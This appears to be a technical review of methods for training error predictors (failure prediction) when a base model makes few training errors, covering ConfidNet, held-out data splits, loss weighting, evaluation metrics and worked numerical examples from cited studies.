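# Training an error predictor when the model makes few errors on its training data

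## What an error predictor is and why it runs short of errors

An error predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that another model, called the base model, is wrong about a given input. The base model may classify photographs, mark the road and the pedestrians in a camera frame, or write requests to outside software. Researchers also call this task failure prediction, misclassification detection or confidence estimation. Training an error predictor requires examples of the base model's mistakes, but a modern neural network makes very few mistakes on its own training data. Much of the research on error predictors is therefore about where to get more examples.

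### Training in two stages

An engineer first trains the base model on inputs paired with correct answers, then freezes its parameters. The engineer runs the frozen model on a set of examples with known answers and gives each example an error label, which is 1 if the model's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The engineer then trains another model to predict the error label, usually with binary cross-entropy loss. For an example with error label e and predicted error probability p, the loss is −e log p − (1 − e) log(1 − p), so a confident but wrong prediction produces a large loss.

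In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) use close to the simplest version of an error predictor. They trained an image classifier, set aside part of the data as a "probe set", recorded which probe images the classifier got right, and trained a second image network on those records. They labeled correct predictions 1, the opposite of the convention here. The second network takes only the image as input, so it can score a new image without running the base model.

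Other error predictors use the base model's internal activations. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that call software tools. Its error predictor is a logistic regression on the model's hidden state, the vector of internal activations, at the last token of the call. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Its error predictor is a second network that takes as input the image, the first network's output and several of the first network's intermediate layers.

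The score becomes useful once someone sets a threshold on it. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier with a "reject option", which gives its answer when confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. When it abstains, the system can hand the case to a person, switch to a backup system with other sensors, or sound an alarm.

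Tran and Aygun (2026) give an example in *WisdomNet* from their own work on protein crystals. An expert who must not miss a crystal has to check every image that an ordinary classifier labels negative, which makes the classifier useless. Putting doubtful images in a separate group reduces the checking, but only if the group is small and contains the mistakes.

### How to grade the scores

Accuracy is a poor measure of an error predictor. The base rate is the share of examples in a dataset that the base model gets wrong. If it is 5%, a predictor that labels every output as correct is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) raised this problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and proposed measuring how well the predictor ranks outputs by their chance of being wrong, using metrics that need no threshold.

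Suppose ten examples are sorted from highest to lowest error score. The base model is wrong on two of them, so the base rate of errors is 20%.

| Rank by error score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's output | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct case. Two errors and eight correct cases make 16 pairs. The error at rank 1 outranks all eight correct cases and the error at rank 4 outranks six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random scores get 0.5. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct cases flagged.)

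**AUPR-Error** is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each rank where an error appears. Here the precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average is 0.75. Random scores get roughly the base rate, 0.2.

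**FPR at 95% TPR** is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. With only two errors, catching 95% means catching both. The threshold is then at rank 4, where it also flags two of the eight correct cases, so the rate is 25%.

Papers disagree about which class is positive, and the choice affects this last measure. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) treats errors as positives, as above. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) treats correct predictions as positives, so its figure is the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions. In the toy ranking, accepting all eight correct predictions also accepts the error at rank 4 but rejects the one at rank 1, so the measure is 50% instead of 25%. *Average of Pruning* (2023) uses both conventions, with errors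 as negatives for the false positive rate and as positives for the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Making errors rarer also affects the measures differently. Replacing each correct case in the toy ranking with ten at the same place gives 80 correct cases and two errors, a base rate of 2.4%. AUROC stays at 0.875 and the false positive rate at 25%, but AUPR-Error falls to about 0.55 because 20 correct cases now rank above the second error. Someone reviewing the flagged cases would have to look at 22 examples to catch both errors, up from four.

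AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Yeats and colleagues value this because it lets them compare models that err at different rates, while Hendrycks and Gimpel consider it a drawback. To compare AUPR across models, Yeats and colleagues divide it by the base rate.

Putting correct answers in the positive class makes a weak score look good. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve with each class as the positive one, for several ways of judging a language model's answers. On one reading-comprehension test, the entropy of the model's output (how spread out its probabilities are) barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 55%. Its precision-recall area was 91% with correct answers as positives and 12% with errors as positives.

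### Why the errors run out

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong once training is finished. Its held-out error is the share it gets wrong among labelled examples not used in training, which estimates how often it will err on new data from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the difference between performance on the training data and on new data the generalization gap. A model overfits when it matches its training data very well but does much worse on new data. A model is overparameterized when it has many more adjustable parameters than training examples, although *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) warns that the parameter count is only a rough guide.

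Suppose a base model trains on 50,000 examples and ends at 99.9% training accuracy, which leaves 50 errors. If the same model errs on 5% of new data, it would make 2,500 errors on 50,000 new examples. An error predictor trained on those new examples would have 50 times as many errors to learn from as one trained on the training set.

Both numbers are realistic. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and the network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on it had a test error of 4.96%. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports training and test accuracy for several networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns below show counts calculated from those percentages.

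| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Errors in 50,000 training images | Errors per 50,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.90% | 81.22% | 50 | 9,390 |
| Inception | 100.0% | 89.05% | about 0 | 5,475 |
| Inception, trained on random labels | 100.0% | 9.78% | about 0 | 45,110 |

The Inception network has about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for each training image. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones, which left no pattern to learn, and the network still fitted all of them. The error labels on the training data are therefore practically all zeros for both Inception networks, even though the one trained on true labels fails on about a ninth of new images and the one trained on random labels fails on nine tenths. An error predictor cannot learn from those labels how often a network will fail on new images, or on which ones.

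Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, attribute the small number of errors to overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues would not call it overfitting when a network fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well; their term is "benign interpolation". The distinction hardly matters for the error predictor, which has few errors to learn from when training error is low, whether or not the base model does well on new data.

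Fresh labelled data often contains few errors too. Besnier and colleagues point out that the spare set is usually small, because most of the labelled data goes to the base model, and that a good base model makes few mistakes on it. In their tool-call experiment, Yeats and colleagues had 750 examples per language model and trained on 70% of them. Their main analysis included only models with accuracy above 80%, which leaves at most about 105 training errors per model, spread over six types of mistake.

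Totakura and Chakraborty avoided a shortage of errors by deliberately training a weak base model, which classified only 64% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This gives plenty of errors, but *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* cautions that an inaccurate classifier may make mistakes that are easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC.

Tran and Aygun conjecture that some of an accurate model's correct answers are "lucky", meaning that the model could easily have got them wrong. If so, an error label of 0 does not always mark a safe input.

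### What the source of the errors decides

An error predictor estimates

Pr_Q(base model wrong | x)

where x is the input and Q is the distribution that the error labels came from. The formula follows from the loss. Suppose that a share q of the examples that look like x under Q are errors. The average cross-entropy for a forecast p is then −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and it is lowest at p = q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictor's output approaches the error rate under Q, which may be far from the error rate in use.

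If Q is a training set that the base model fits perfectly, q is zero everywhere and the ideal predictor outputs zero for every input. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that a predictor trained on errors from the training set will generally underestimate uncertainty on new data. They train theirs on errors from outside the training set, and say these may come from familiar or unfamiliar kinds of input, "depending on what we care about".

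Q matters because the predictor has to score inputs that it never saw in training, and it does so by their similarity to inputs that it did see. This is true even if the base model is fixed and each input has one correct answer, so that whether the model is wrong on an input doesn't depend on the other data. Suppose that most of the errors in Q come from blurred photographs. The predictor will probably learn to give blurred photographs high scores, and may give a low score to a sharp photograph of an object that the base model always confuses with another. If Q merely contains too many errors overall, a later correction for the base rate can bring the scores back down, but it can't make up for a kind of mistake that is missing from Q.

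So there are three questions to ask of any method for getting more errors:

- **How many errors does it yield?** Fifty examples may be too few to show any pattern.
- **Whose errors are they?** They may be the base model's own, or those of a sibling model, which comes from the same training recipe but with other data or another random start. A sibling may fail in other places.
- **On which inputs do they occur?** A natural error is a mistake on an unaltered input. An induced error is one that somebody provoked by altering or generating the input, and such an input may look like nothing the base model will meet in use.

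The easiest remedy is to keep the training set and change the loss, so that the predictor learns from a more detailed signal than whether the base model was right or wrong. ConfidNet, the error predictor of Corbière and colleagues, works this way. Engineers can also hold labelled data back from the base model and collect its errors there. Cross-validation lets them do this without giving up that data permanently. They split the dataset into parts, train a model of the same kind on all the parts but one, record its errors on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. They can also make the inputs harder, by masking or blurring them, by computing a small change that flips the base model's answer, or by generating new inputs on which it fails. With models that write text or code, they can sample many answers to the same question and keep the wrong ones, or add wrong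 answers written by a person or another model.

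## Fitting on the training set anyway

An engineer who trains the error predictor on the base model's own training data can replace the error label with a graded target or weight the few errors more heavily in the loss. ConfidNet (Corbière et al., 2019) is the standard example of using a graded target.

### How ConfidNet works

A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which gives every class a probability, and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. That highest probability, the softmax confidence, is the simplest score for predicting errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls it the canonical baseline. However, a classifier can make a mistake with high confidence.

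ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and the classifier outputs 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for fox. The softmax confidence is 0.6, but the true-class probability is 0.3. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 means the classifier is right, because no other class can have more. A value below 1/K means it is wrong, because another class must have more than 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the classifier may be right or wrong.

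Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so a second network has to estimate this probability. Corbière and colleagues froze the trained classifier and attached five dense layers to its penultimate layer, which together output a number between 0 and 1. They trained these layers on the classifier's own training images, minimizing the squared difference between the output and the true-class probability. They then copied the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tuned the copy for the confidence task.

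| Dataset | AUPR-Error, softmax confidence | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), small network | 37.70% | 57.37% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.18% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36% | 49.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99% | 73.68% |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 48.53% | 50.51% |

The gains are modest except on MNIST. Corbière and colleagues also trained the second network on plain right-or-wrong labels with binary cross-entropy. This scored 47.95% on CIFAR-10 and 48.96% on CamVid, above softmax confidence but below ConfidNet. They suggest that when errors are few, the graded target helps because it carries finer information about each example. One of the paper's reviewers said the advantage over plain labels was not statistically significant.

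### What happens at zero training error

The same reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues raised a more basic objection. If the classifier makes no training errors, the true class is the top class on every training example, so the true-class probability equals the softmax confidence. If the classifier in the example above had given 0.6 to cat, both numbers would be 0.6. ConfidNet would then learn to reproduce a number that the classifier already outputs.

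Another reviewer pointed out that a milder form of the problem affects any classifier that fits its training data well, since the two numbers then differ on only a few examples. They suggested using held-out data or making the loss more sensitive to errors. They also noted that the guarantees at 1/2 and 1/K apply to the true-class probability itself and need not hold for ConfidNet's estimate of it.

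Not all the classifiers in the 2019 experiments had reached zero training error. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.56% of its training images right, which would leave about 2,200 errors among 50,000 images. We can't infer from ConfidNet's results on CIFAR-100 how well it would work with 50 training errors or none.

Besnier and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing ConfidNet with two base models, SegNet and the more accurate DeepLab v3+. They used BDD Anomaly, a set of street scenes whose test images contain motorcycles and trains, which are absent from the training images.

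| Base model | FPR at 95% TPR, softmax confidence | FPR at 95% TPR, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 63.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepLab v3+ | 60.3% | 64.5% |

Lower is better, so ConfidNet does better than softmax confidence with SegNet but worse with DeepLab v3+. Besnier and colleagues' explanation is that a more accurate network makes fewer errors for ConfidNet to learn from. That is plausible, but the comparison uses one dataset, the two networks differ in more than accuracy, and the test mixes ordinary mistakes with unfamiliar objects.

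### Which errors survive training

A training error means the model's answer differs from the label. The label may be wrong. The input may be ambiguous, like a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Or the input may be atypical, with too few similar examples for the model to learn from, like the only photograph of a cat in a costume.

Long enough training can remove all of these errors, since the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted even random labels. The errors that remain therefore depend on when training stops. Wrong labels in the training set can also make the error labels wrong. If the model has fitted a wrong label, the error label is 0 although the model's answer is false. If it has not, the error label may be 1 although the model's answer is true. In their longer 2020 paper, Corbière and colleagues state the guarantees at 1/2 and 1/K only for a "properly labelled example".

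How many of the surviving errors are mislabelled depends on how many wrong labels the dataset has. *To Add or Not to Add* (2026) works out a related case. It trains a small classifier on trusted images and asks how likely the label on some other image is to be right, when the classifier gives that label a probability l. Suppose that a share λ of the labels in the dataset are right, and that wrong labels fall evenly on the other C − 1 classes. Then

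Pr(label right) = λl / [λl + (1 − λ)(1 − l)/(C − 1)]

With ten classes and l = 0.05, the label has a 90% chance of being right if 95% of the dataset's labels are right, but only a 32% chance if half of them are. So in a fairly clean dataset, a low probability usually means that the image is hard, not that the label is wrong. But if l = 0.001, the label is probably wrong even in the cleaner dataset, with only a 15% chance of being right.

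These figures don't carry over exactly to a base model, because training has already pushed its output toward the label, but they still point to a problem for ConfidNet. Its targets are lowest for the images where the classifier gives the label the least probability, and those images are the most likely to be mislabeled.

An error predictor would learn different things from each kind of error. If the labelling mistakes are random, the mislabelled images look like any others, and the predictor can only memorize them. If annotators regularly mix up two breeds of dog, it will learn to flag both breeds. It can learn to flag ambiguous inputs, such as blurred or borderline cases, which is useful because the model will often get new inputs of that sort wrong too. Atypical inputs have little in common, so the predictor may learn at most that the model is more likely to get unusual inputs wrong.

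These kinds are hard to tell apart automatically. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), for instance, assumes that every input has exactly one true class, which excludes ambiguous inputs. For a reliable count, people would need to check the surviving errors by hand.

Many of the mistakes a base model makes on new inputs have no counterpart among its training errors, because the model can memorize an example without learning anything that carries over to similar inputs. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified 34% of new images, nearly eight times its error rate on the training set.

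### Training-set errors on ImageNet

In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) tried the approach on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their base models was a vision transformer that classified 83.90% of the validation images correctly. The error predictor started as a copy of that network with a single output. They trained it for one pass over the base model's training images, with four different losses.

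| Loss | Errors flagged | Correct cases accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.02% | 99.99% | 51.6% |
| Focal | 1.35% | 99.15% | 52.4% |
| True-class probability | 0.00% | 99.73% | 60.1% |
| Steep slope | 38.27% | 87.52% | 73.7% |

The first three predictors accept nearly everything. For the true-class probability, this is partly because Luo and colleagues count an error as flagged only if its confidence score is at most 1/1,000. Its AUROC shows that it ranks errors somewhat better than chance, while cross-entropy and focal loss barely do.

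Luo and colleagues give two causes: correct cases far outnumber errors, and on complex data the errors look much like the correct cases. Giving errors more weight helps only with the imbalance.

A short calculation shows why. Without weights, the ideal prediction for an input is q, the share of errors among examples that look like it. If the loss multiplies each error by a weight w, the ideal prediction becomes

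p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

When an input's error probability q is 1%, weighting errors by w = 20 raises the ideal prediction p from 1% to about 17%. But p always increases with q, so the ideal ranking of inputs stays the same. If the predictor can't distinguish errors from correct cases, q is about the same for every input, and a larger weight raises all the scores together. Luo and colleagues found this pattern when they increased the weight on errors in the cross-entropy loss.

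| Weight on errors | Errors flagged | Correct cases accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 99.99% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 2.98% | 97.86% | 52.1% |
| 10 | 55.52% | 46.04% | 51.5% |
| 15 | 94.52% | 5.06% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 99.52% | 0.26% | 51.5% |

At a weight of 20, the predictor flags almost every error but also almost every correct case, and its ranking is no better than before.

The steep slope loss changes the shape of the penalty. Let u be the predictor's raw score, with positive values meaning that an error is likely. The loss on an error is

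exp(−a·u/(1 + |u|)) − exp(−a)

and the loss on a correct case is

exp(b·u/(1 + |u|)) − exp(−b)

Luo and colleagues used a = 3 and b = 1 for the transformer. The loss can then reach about 20 on an error but only 2.4 on a correct case, so this loss also gives errors more weight. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and it flattens for examples far on the wrong side. For an error, the slope at u = −10 is about a ninth of the slope at u = −1. An error that the predictor cannot fit, perhaps because its label is wrong, therefore has little influence on training.

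With unlimited data, the steep slope loss would rank inputs by q, just as cross-entropy does, so its advantage must come from how the predictor learns in a single pass over limited data. The advantage is almost zero on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC is 92.22%, compared with 92.12% for the true-class probability.

Luo and colleagues also tried class-balanced weights, which depend on the number of examples in each class. These raised the AUROC to 65.6% with cross-entropy and 69.5% with focal loss, while the steep slope loss reached 73.3% without them and 73.1% with them. The improvement for cross-entropy is odd because fixed weights had no effect. The formula weights each class by (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), where n is its number of examples. With β = 0.999, as they set it, the weight levels off once n passes about 10,000. If the base model errs on even 1% of the 1.2 million training images, errors and correct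 cases get almost equal weights, so something else in the training probably produced the improvement.

The ImageNet comparison also leaves out softmax confidence, so it doesn't show whether the best of these predictors beats a score the classifier already provides. The reported AUPR-Error for the steep slope loss is 10.3%, well below the base rate of 16.1%, although its AUROC is the highest of the four. A ranking that good should score above the base rate, so the AUPR-Error calculation may have reversed the order, which makes AUROC the safer measure here.

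### Making the few errors count for more

Weighting errors more heavily works better when errors are fairly common. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains a predictor to find wrong steps in a language model's medical reasoning. Errors make up 26% of its training examples, so a weight of 3 on each error roughly balances the two classes. Results were similar for weights from 2 to 5. With 50 errors among 50,000 examples, the balancing weight would be 999. The predictor would still have only 50 errors to learn from, and any that were mislabelled would also count 999 times.

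Balancing also inflates the predicted probabilities, so they can't be read directly as error rates. *HaloProbe* (2026), which looks for objects that a vision-language model describes but are not in the image, corrects for this with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the balanced predictor's probability for each class by that class's natural frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the balanced predictor gives an error probability of 90% and the natural frequency of errors is 1%, the corrected probability is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. *HaloProbe* estimates the natural frequencies with a separate model, so they can vary from case to case.

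Focal loss weights examples by how hard they are, rather than by whether they are errors. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − r)², where r is the probability the predictor gives to the correct error label. The multiplier is 0.01 for an easy example with r = 0.9 and 0.81 for a hard one with r = 0.1. This stops thousands of easy cases that the model got right from dominating training. But hard examples get a high weight whether they are informative or mislabeled.

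Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, warn that methods which emphasize rare examples can overfit them. They instead use a form of meta-learning, which takes a trial training step on one part of the data and tests the result on another part, where the share of correct predictions is chosen at random between 0 and 100%. The actual update reduces the loss on both parts. This discourages the predictor from relying on a particular base rate, and they report improvements on image classification and depth estimation. The test batches still come from the same pool of errors, so the method cannot add kinds of mistakes that are missing from the pool.

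### Collecting errors before training is finished

A base model makes many more errors early in training than at the end. An engineer can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters, partway through training and record which training examples that copy gets wrong.

Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, collected such errors continuously. Their classifier maps each image to a point in a feature space and picks the class with the nearest center. They trained a small confidence model alongside it, using only the images the classifier had just got wrong. The confidence model outputs a spread for each image. The system samples points around the image's position with that spread and averages their class probabilities, so a larger spread usually lowers the confidence.

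On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 18.9% when the confidence model was trained on all training images and 1.1% when it was trained only on errors. With an ordinary classifier, though, training on errors reduced it only from 19.1% to 18.3%, so most of the benefit depended on the distance-based classifier. Total training on CIFAR-100 took 1.7 times as long as usual.

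Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A score of 71% for every image would be perfectly calibrated for a classifier with 71% accuracy, but the score's AUROC would be 50%. These results therefore don't show whether early errors help to identify later ones.

Errors from early in training may not be suitable for training the predictor, because they come from a weaker model. Some occur on inputs that stay difficult, including some that the finished model has only memorized. Others occur because the model had not yet learned something, and a predictor trained on them would predict errors on inputs that the finished model handles well.

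### Graded targets since 2025

Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, predict a quantity, nitrogen oxide emissions, instead of a class. They train a confidence output together with the main model, with exp(−e/5) as its target, where e is the size of the error in the original units. An error of 1 gives a target of 0.82 and an error of 5 gives 0.37. A model that predicts a quantity is rarely exactly right, so the target still varies when the fit is good. The average error was 0.202 over all predictions and 0.070 over the most confident tenth. But if the model overfits, its training errors are smaller than its errors on new data. Potts and colleagues fit their final trust score on validation data.

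Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *$TCP_\alpha$*, revise ConfidNet's target for a classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. Every correct prediction gets a target of exactly 1. An error gets

t / (m + t + α)

where t is the true-class probability, m is the top probability and α is a constant that they set to 1/K. With their 12 classes, an error's target is always below 0.46, so the targets of errors and correct cases never overlap. The drawback is that the target says nothing about differences between correct cases. At zero training error it is 1 for every example, which is even less informative than the true-class probability.

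They compared several ways of training on this target, with about eight correct cases for each error.

| Method | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no training | 50.6% | 83.6% |
| Right-or-wrong labels, cross-entropy | 25.9% | 76.8% |
| Right-or-wrong labels, focal loss | 24.3% | 78.5% |
| New target, no correction for imbalance | 74.3% | 91.3% |
| New target, duplicated errors | 29.9% | 81.7% |
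| New target, fixed share of errors in each batch | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The best method put 20 errors in every batch of 64 and gave more weight to errors from classes that had few errors. Singh and colleagues blame overfitting for the poor result from duplicating errors. But the best method also repeats the same errors many times, so it isn't clear why it helps so much while duplication does harm.

These errors may not come from a training set that the classifier had fitted well. There was one error for every eight correct cases, which is about what the classifier's reported F1 score of 0.89 would suggest for new recordings. The error predictor's near-perfect ranking also did not carry over to another collection of raga recordings, where its AUROC was 62.6%, compared with 80.6% for softmax confidence. Fine-tuning the error predictor on 5% of the labelled samples from the new collection raised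 its AUROC to 98.2%. The base model had not trained on those samples, so they were held-out data.

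## Holding out labelled data

Held-out recordings greatly improved the raga error predictor. An engineer can plan for this by keeping some labelled examples out of the base model's training data and collecting the model's errors on them.

### The procedure

1. Split the labelled data at random into a training part and a held-out part. Related examples, such as frames from one video or scans of one patient, should go into the same part. Otherwise the held-out examples will be near-copies of training examples.
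2. Train the base model on the training part only, then freeze it.
3. Run the base model on the held-out part and give each example an error label.
4. Train the error predictor on most of the held-out examples, and keep the rest to set its threshold and measure how well it works.

This takes little extra computing. The main cost is the labelled data that the base model has to do without.

Lahlou and colleagues give a formal version of the procedure as the first algorithm in *DEUP*. It starts with a trained base model h, a loss function l and K held-out examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). It also needs an estimate a(x) of the loss that even the best possible model would have at x. For each held-out example, the algorithm computes

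eᵢ = l(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

It then fits a predictor e(x) to the pairs (xᵢ, eᵢ) by minimizing the squared difference, and returns

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

If l is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then eᵢ is the error label and e(x) estimates the probability that the base model is wrong. Lahlou and colleagues subtract a(x) because they want to know where more training data would help. Suppose a scrawled digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. Any model will get such digits wrong half the time, so e(x) and a(x) are both 0.5 and u(x) is zero. More data would not help, but a system that can abstain should still abstain on them, so e(x) is the right score for predicting errors.

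Their reason for using held-out data is that errors on the training set make the predictor underestimate uncertainty.

### ConfidNet with a tenth of the data held out

All three reviewers of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues asked about held-out data. Corbière and colleagues then trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of each dataset and compared it with the version trained on the base model's training set. The table gives AUPR-Error for both versions.

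| Dataset and base model | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70% | 57.34% | 33.41% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05% | 43.94% | 34.22% |
| SVHN | 48.18% | 50.72% | 47.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36% | 49.94% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99% | 73.68% | 73.85% |
| CamVid | 48.53% | 50.28% | 50.15% |

On both MNIST networks and on SVHN, the held-out version does worse than softmax confidence, which needs no training. In the training-set column, the CIFAR-100 score includes fine-tuning, but the 43.94% score does not.

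In their longer 2020 paper, Corbière and colleagues repeated the image-classification comparisons over five runs and found the same pattern. With the held-out set, AUPR-Error fell from 59.72% to 38.22% on the first MNIST network and from 48.64% to 43.15% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 73.55% to 73.82%, a smaller change than the variation between runs.

Their explanation is that a small held-out set doesn't contain more errors than the training set when the base model is accurate on both. The MNIST networks were more than 97% accurate on both sets. At exactly 97% accuracy, a network would misclassify 180 of the 6,000 held-out images and 1,620 of the other 54,000 training images.

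On CIFAR-100, the base model makes a similar number of errors on the training and held-out sets. It misclassifies about 2,000 of the 45,000 training images (95.56% accuracy) and about 1,700 of the 5,000 held-out images (65.96% accuracy).

In general, if the engineer holds out a share s of the data, the held-out part contains more errors than the training part when

held-out error rate / training error rate > (1 − s) / s

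Holding out 10% of the data yields more errors than the remaining 90% only if the held-out error rate is more than nine times the training error rate. The ratio was 7.7 on CIFAR-100 and probably close to 1 on MNIST. For a base model with 0.1% training error and 5% held-out error, the ratio is 50, and a 10% split of 50,000 examples would give about 250 held-out errors and 45 training errors. Holding out data should help most in that situation, which neither MNIST nor CIFAR-100 tests.

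The CIFAR-100 result suggests that held-out examples may be more useful than training examples. ConfidNet did equally well when trained on held-out images, with slightly fewer errors and a ninth as many images. But ConfidNet also learns from differences between correct cases, so the number of errors doesn't measure all the information it had. It might have scored just as well with a fraction of the training images. A direct test would match the number of errors and the number of correct cases across the two sources, then train the same error predictor on each.

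*Ramifications of incorrect image segmentations* (Al-Dmour, 2022) reports very different values for the same comparison, with 15% held out, but these values are not reliable. In its table, the CIFAR-10 score nearly doubles with held-out data and the CIFAR-100 score falls, while the text describes a general drop and a modest improvement on CIFAR-100. The text also follows the 2019 ConfidNet paper closely, and it expands TCP (true-class probability) as "Transmission Control Protocol", an internet standard.

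### How much to hold out

Corbière and colleagues note that a larger held-out set would provide more errors but make the base model less accurate. For a rough estimate of this trade-off, suppose there are 50,000 labelled examples, and a base model trained on all of them would err on 5% of new inputs. Suppose also that its error rate is proportional to n^−0.3, where n is the number of training examples. The exponent is an assumption, and the real one depends on the task and the model.

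| Share held out | Errors in the held-out set | Base model's error rate | Extra mistakes per 10,000 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 258 | 5.16% | 16 |
| 20% | 535 | 5.35% | 35 |
| 30% | 835 | 5.56% | 56 |
| 50% | 1,539 | 6.16% | 116 |

Holding out 30% of the labelled data instead of 10% more than triples the number of errors available to train the predictor, but the model makes 40 more mistakes per 10,000 inputs. The exponent affects the number of extra mistakes much more than the number of errors available for training. With 30% held out, an exponent of 0.1 gives 777 errors and 18 extra mistakes per 10,000 inputs, while an exponent of 0.5 gives 896 errors and 98 extra mistakes.

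The larger split is worthwhile if the error predictor improves enough to catch the extra mistakes. Suppose the predictor flags a fixed number of outputs for a person to check. With 10% held out, the base model makes 516 mistakes per 10,000 inputs, and if the predictor catches half of them, it misses 258. With 30% held out, the base model makes 556 mistakes, so the predictor has to catch about 54% of them to miss no more than before.

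Measuring such a small improvement also takes a lot of data. If the engineer keeps a fifth of the 258 held-out errors for testing, the test set has 52 errors, and an estimate that the predictor catches half of them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) describes the same difficulty in checking whether language models' confidence signals track their mistakes. Seven models each gave fewer than five wrong answers that they also chose to withdraw, which was too few to judge their signals. For models above 95% accuracy, the check may need 1,000 or more questions.

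### How many labels are enough

Recent results with pretrained models suggest that a simple error predictor can learn from a few hundred labelled examples, provided the model gets many of them wrong. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) used a language model's hidden state to predict whether it would answer a trivia question correctly. The predictor performed robustly with 160 labelled questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with 48,540. The researchers chose question sets that the models answered correctly only some of the time. If half of the 160 answers were wrong, the predictor had 80 errors to learn from. Collecting 80 errors from a base model that errs on 5% of questions would require 1,600 labelled questions.

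*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found similar efficiency on a related task, predicting when a language model needs to call a tool. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across models with 90 labels, and from 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. The labels mark the need for a tool rather than errors, so the result only shows that a simple predictor can extract some signals from hidden states with little data.

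Pretrained models can also remove the need for a split. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) predicts the errors of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the class whose short text description matches it best, so it needs no labelled training set for the task. *ViLU* could therefore use each dataset's whole training set for the error predictor without making CLIP less accurate.

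The error predictor for CLIP was trained on right-or-wrong labels, with extra weight on errors. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 89.5%, compared with 80.8% for CLIP's own confidence, and the false positive rate at 95% TPR fell from 71.3% to 47.4%. Training the predictor to estimate the size of CLIP's loss instead, with the same weighting, gave an AUROC of only 85.7%. For ConfidNet, however, a graded target did better than right-or-wrong labels. This may be because CLIP makes many errors, so its error predictor has less need for the finer information in a graded target, but the two studies also used different models and targets.

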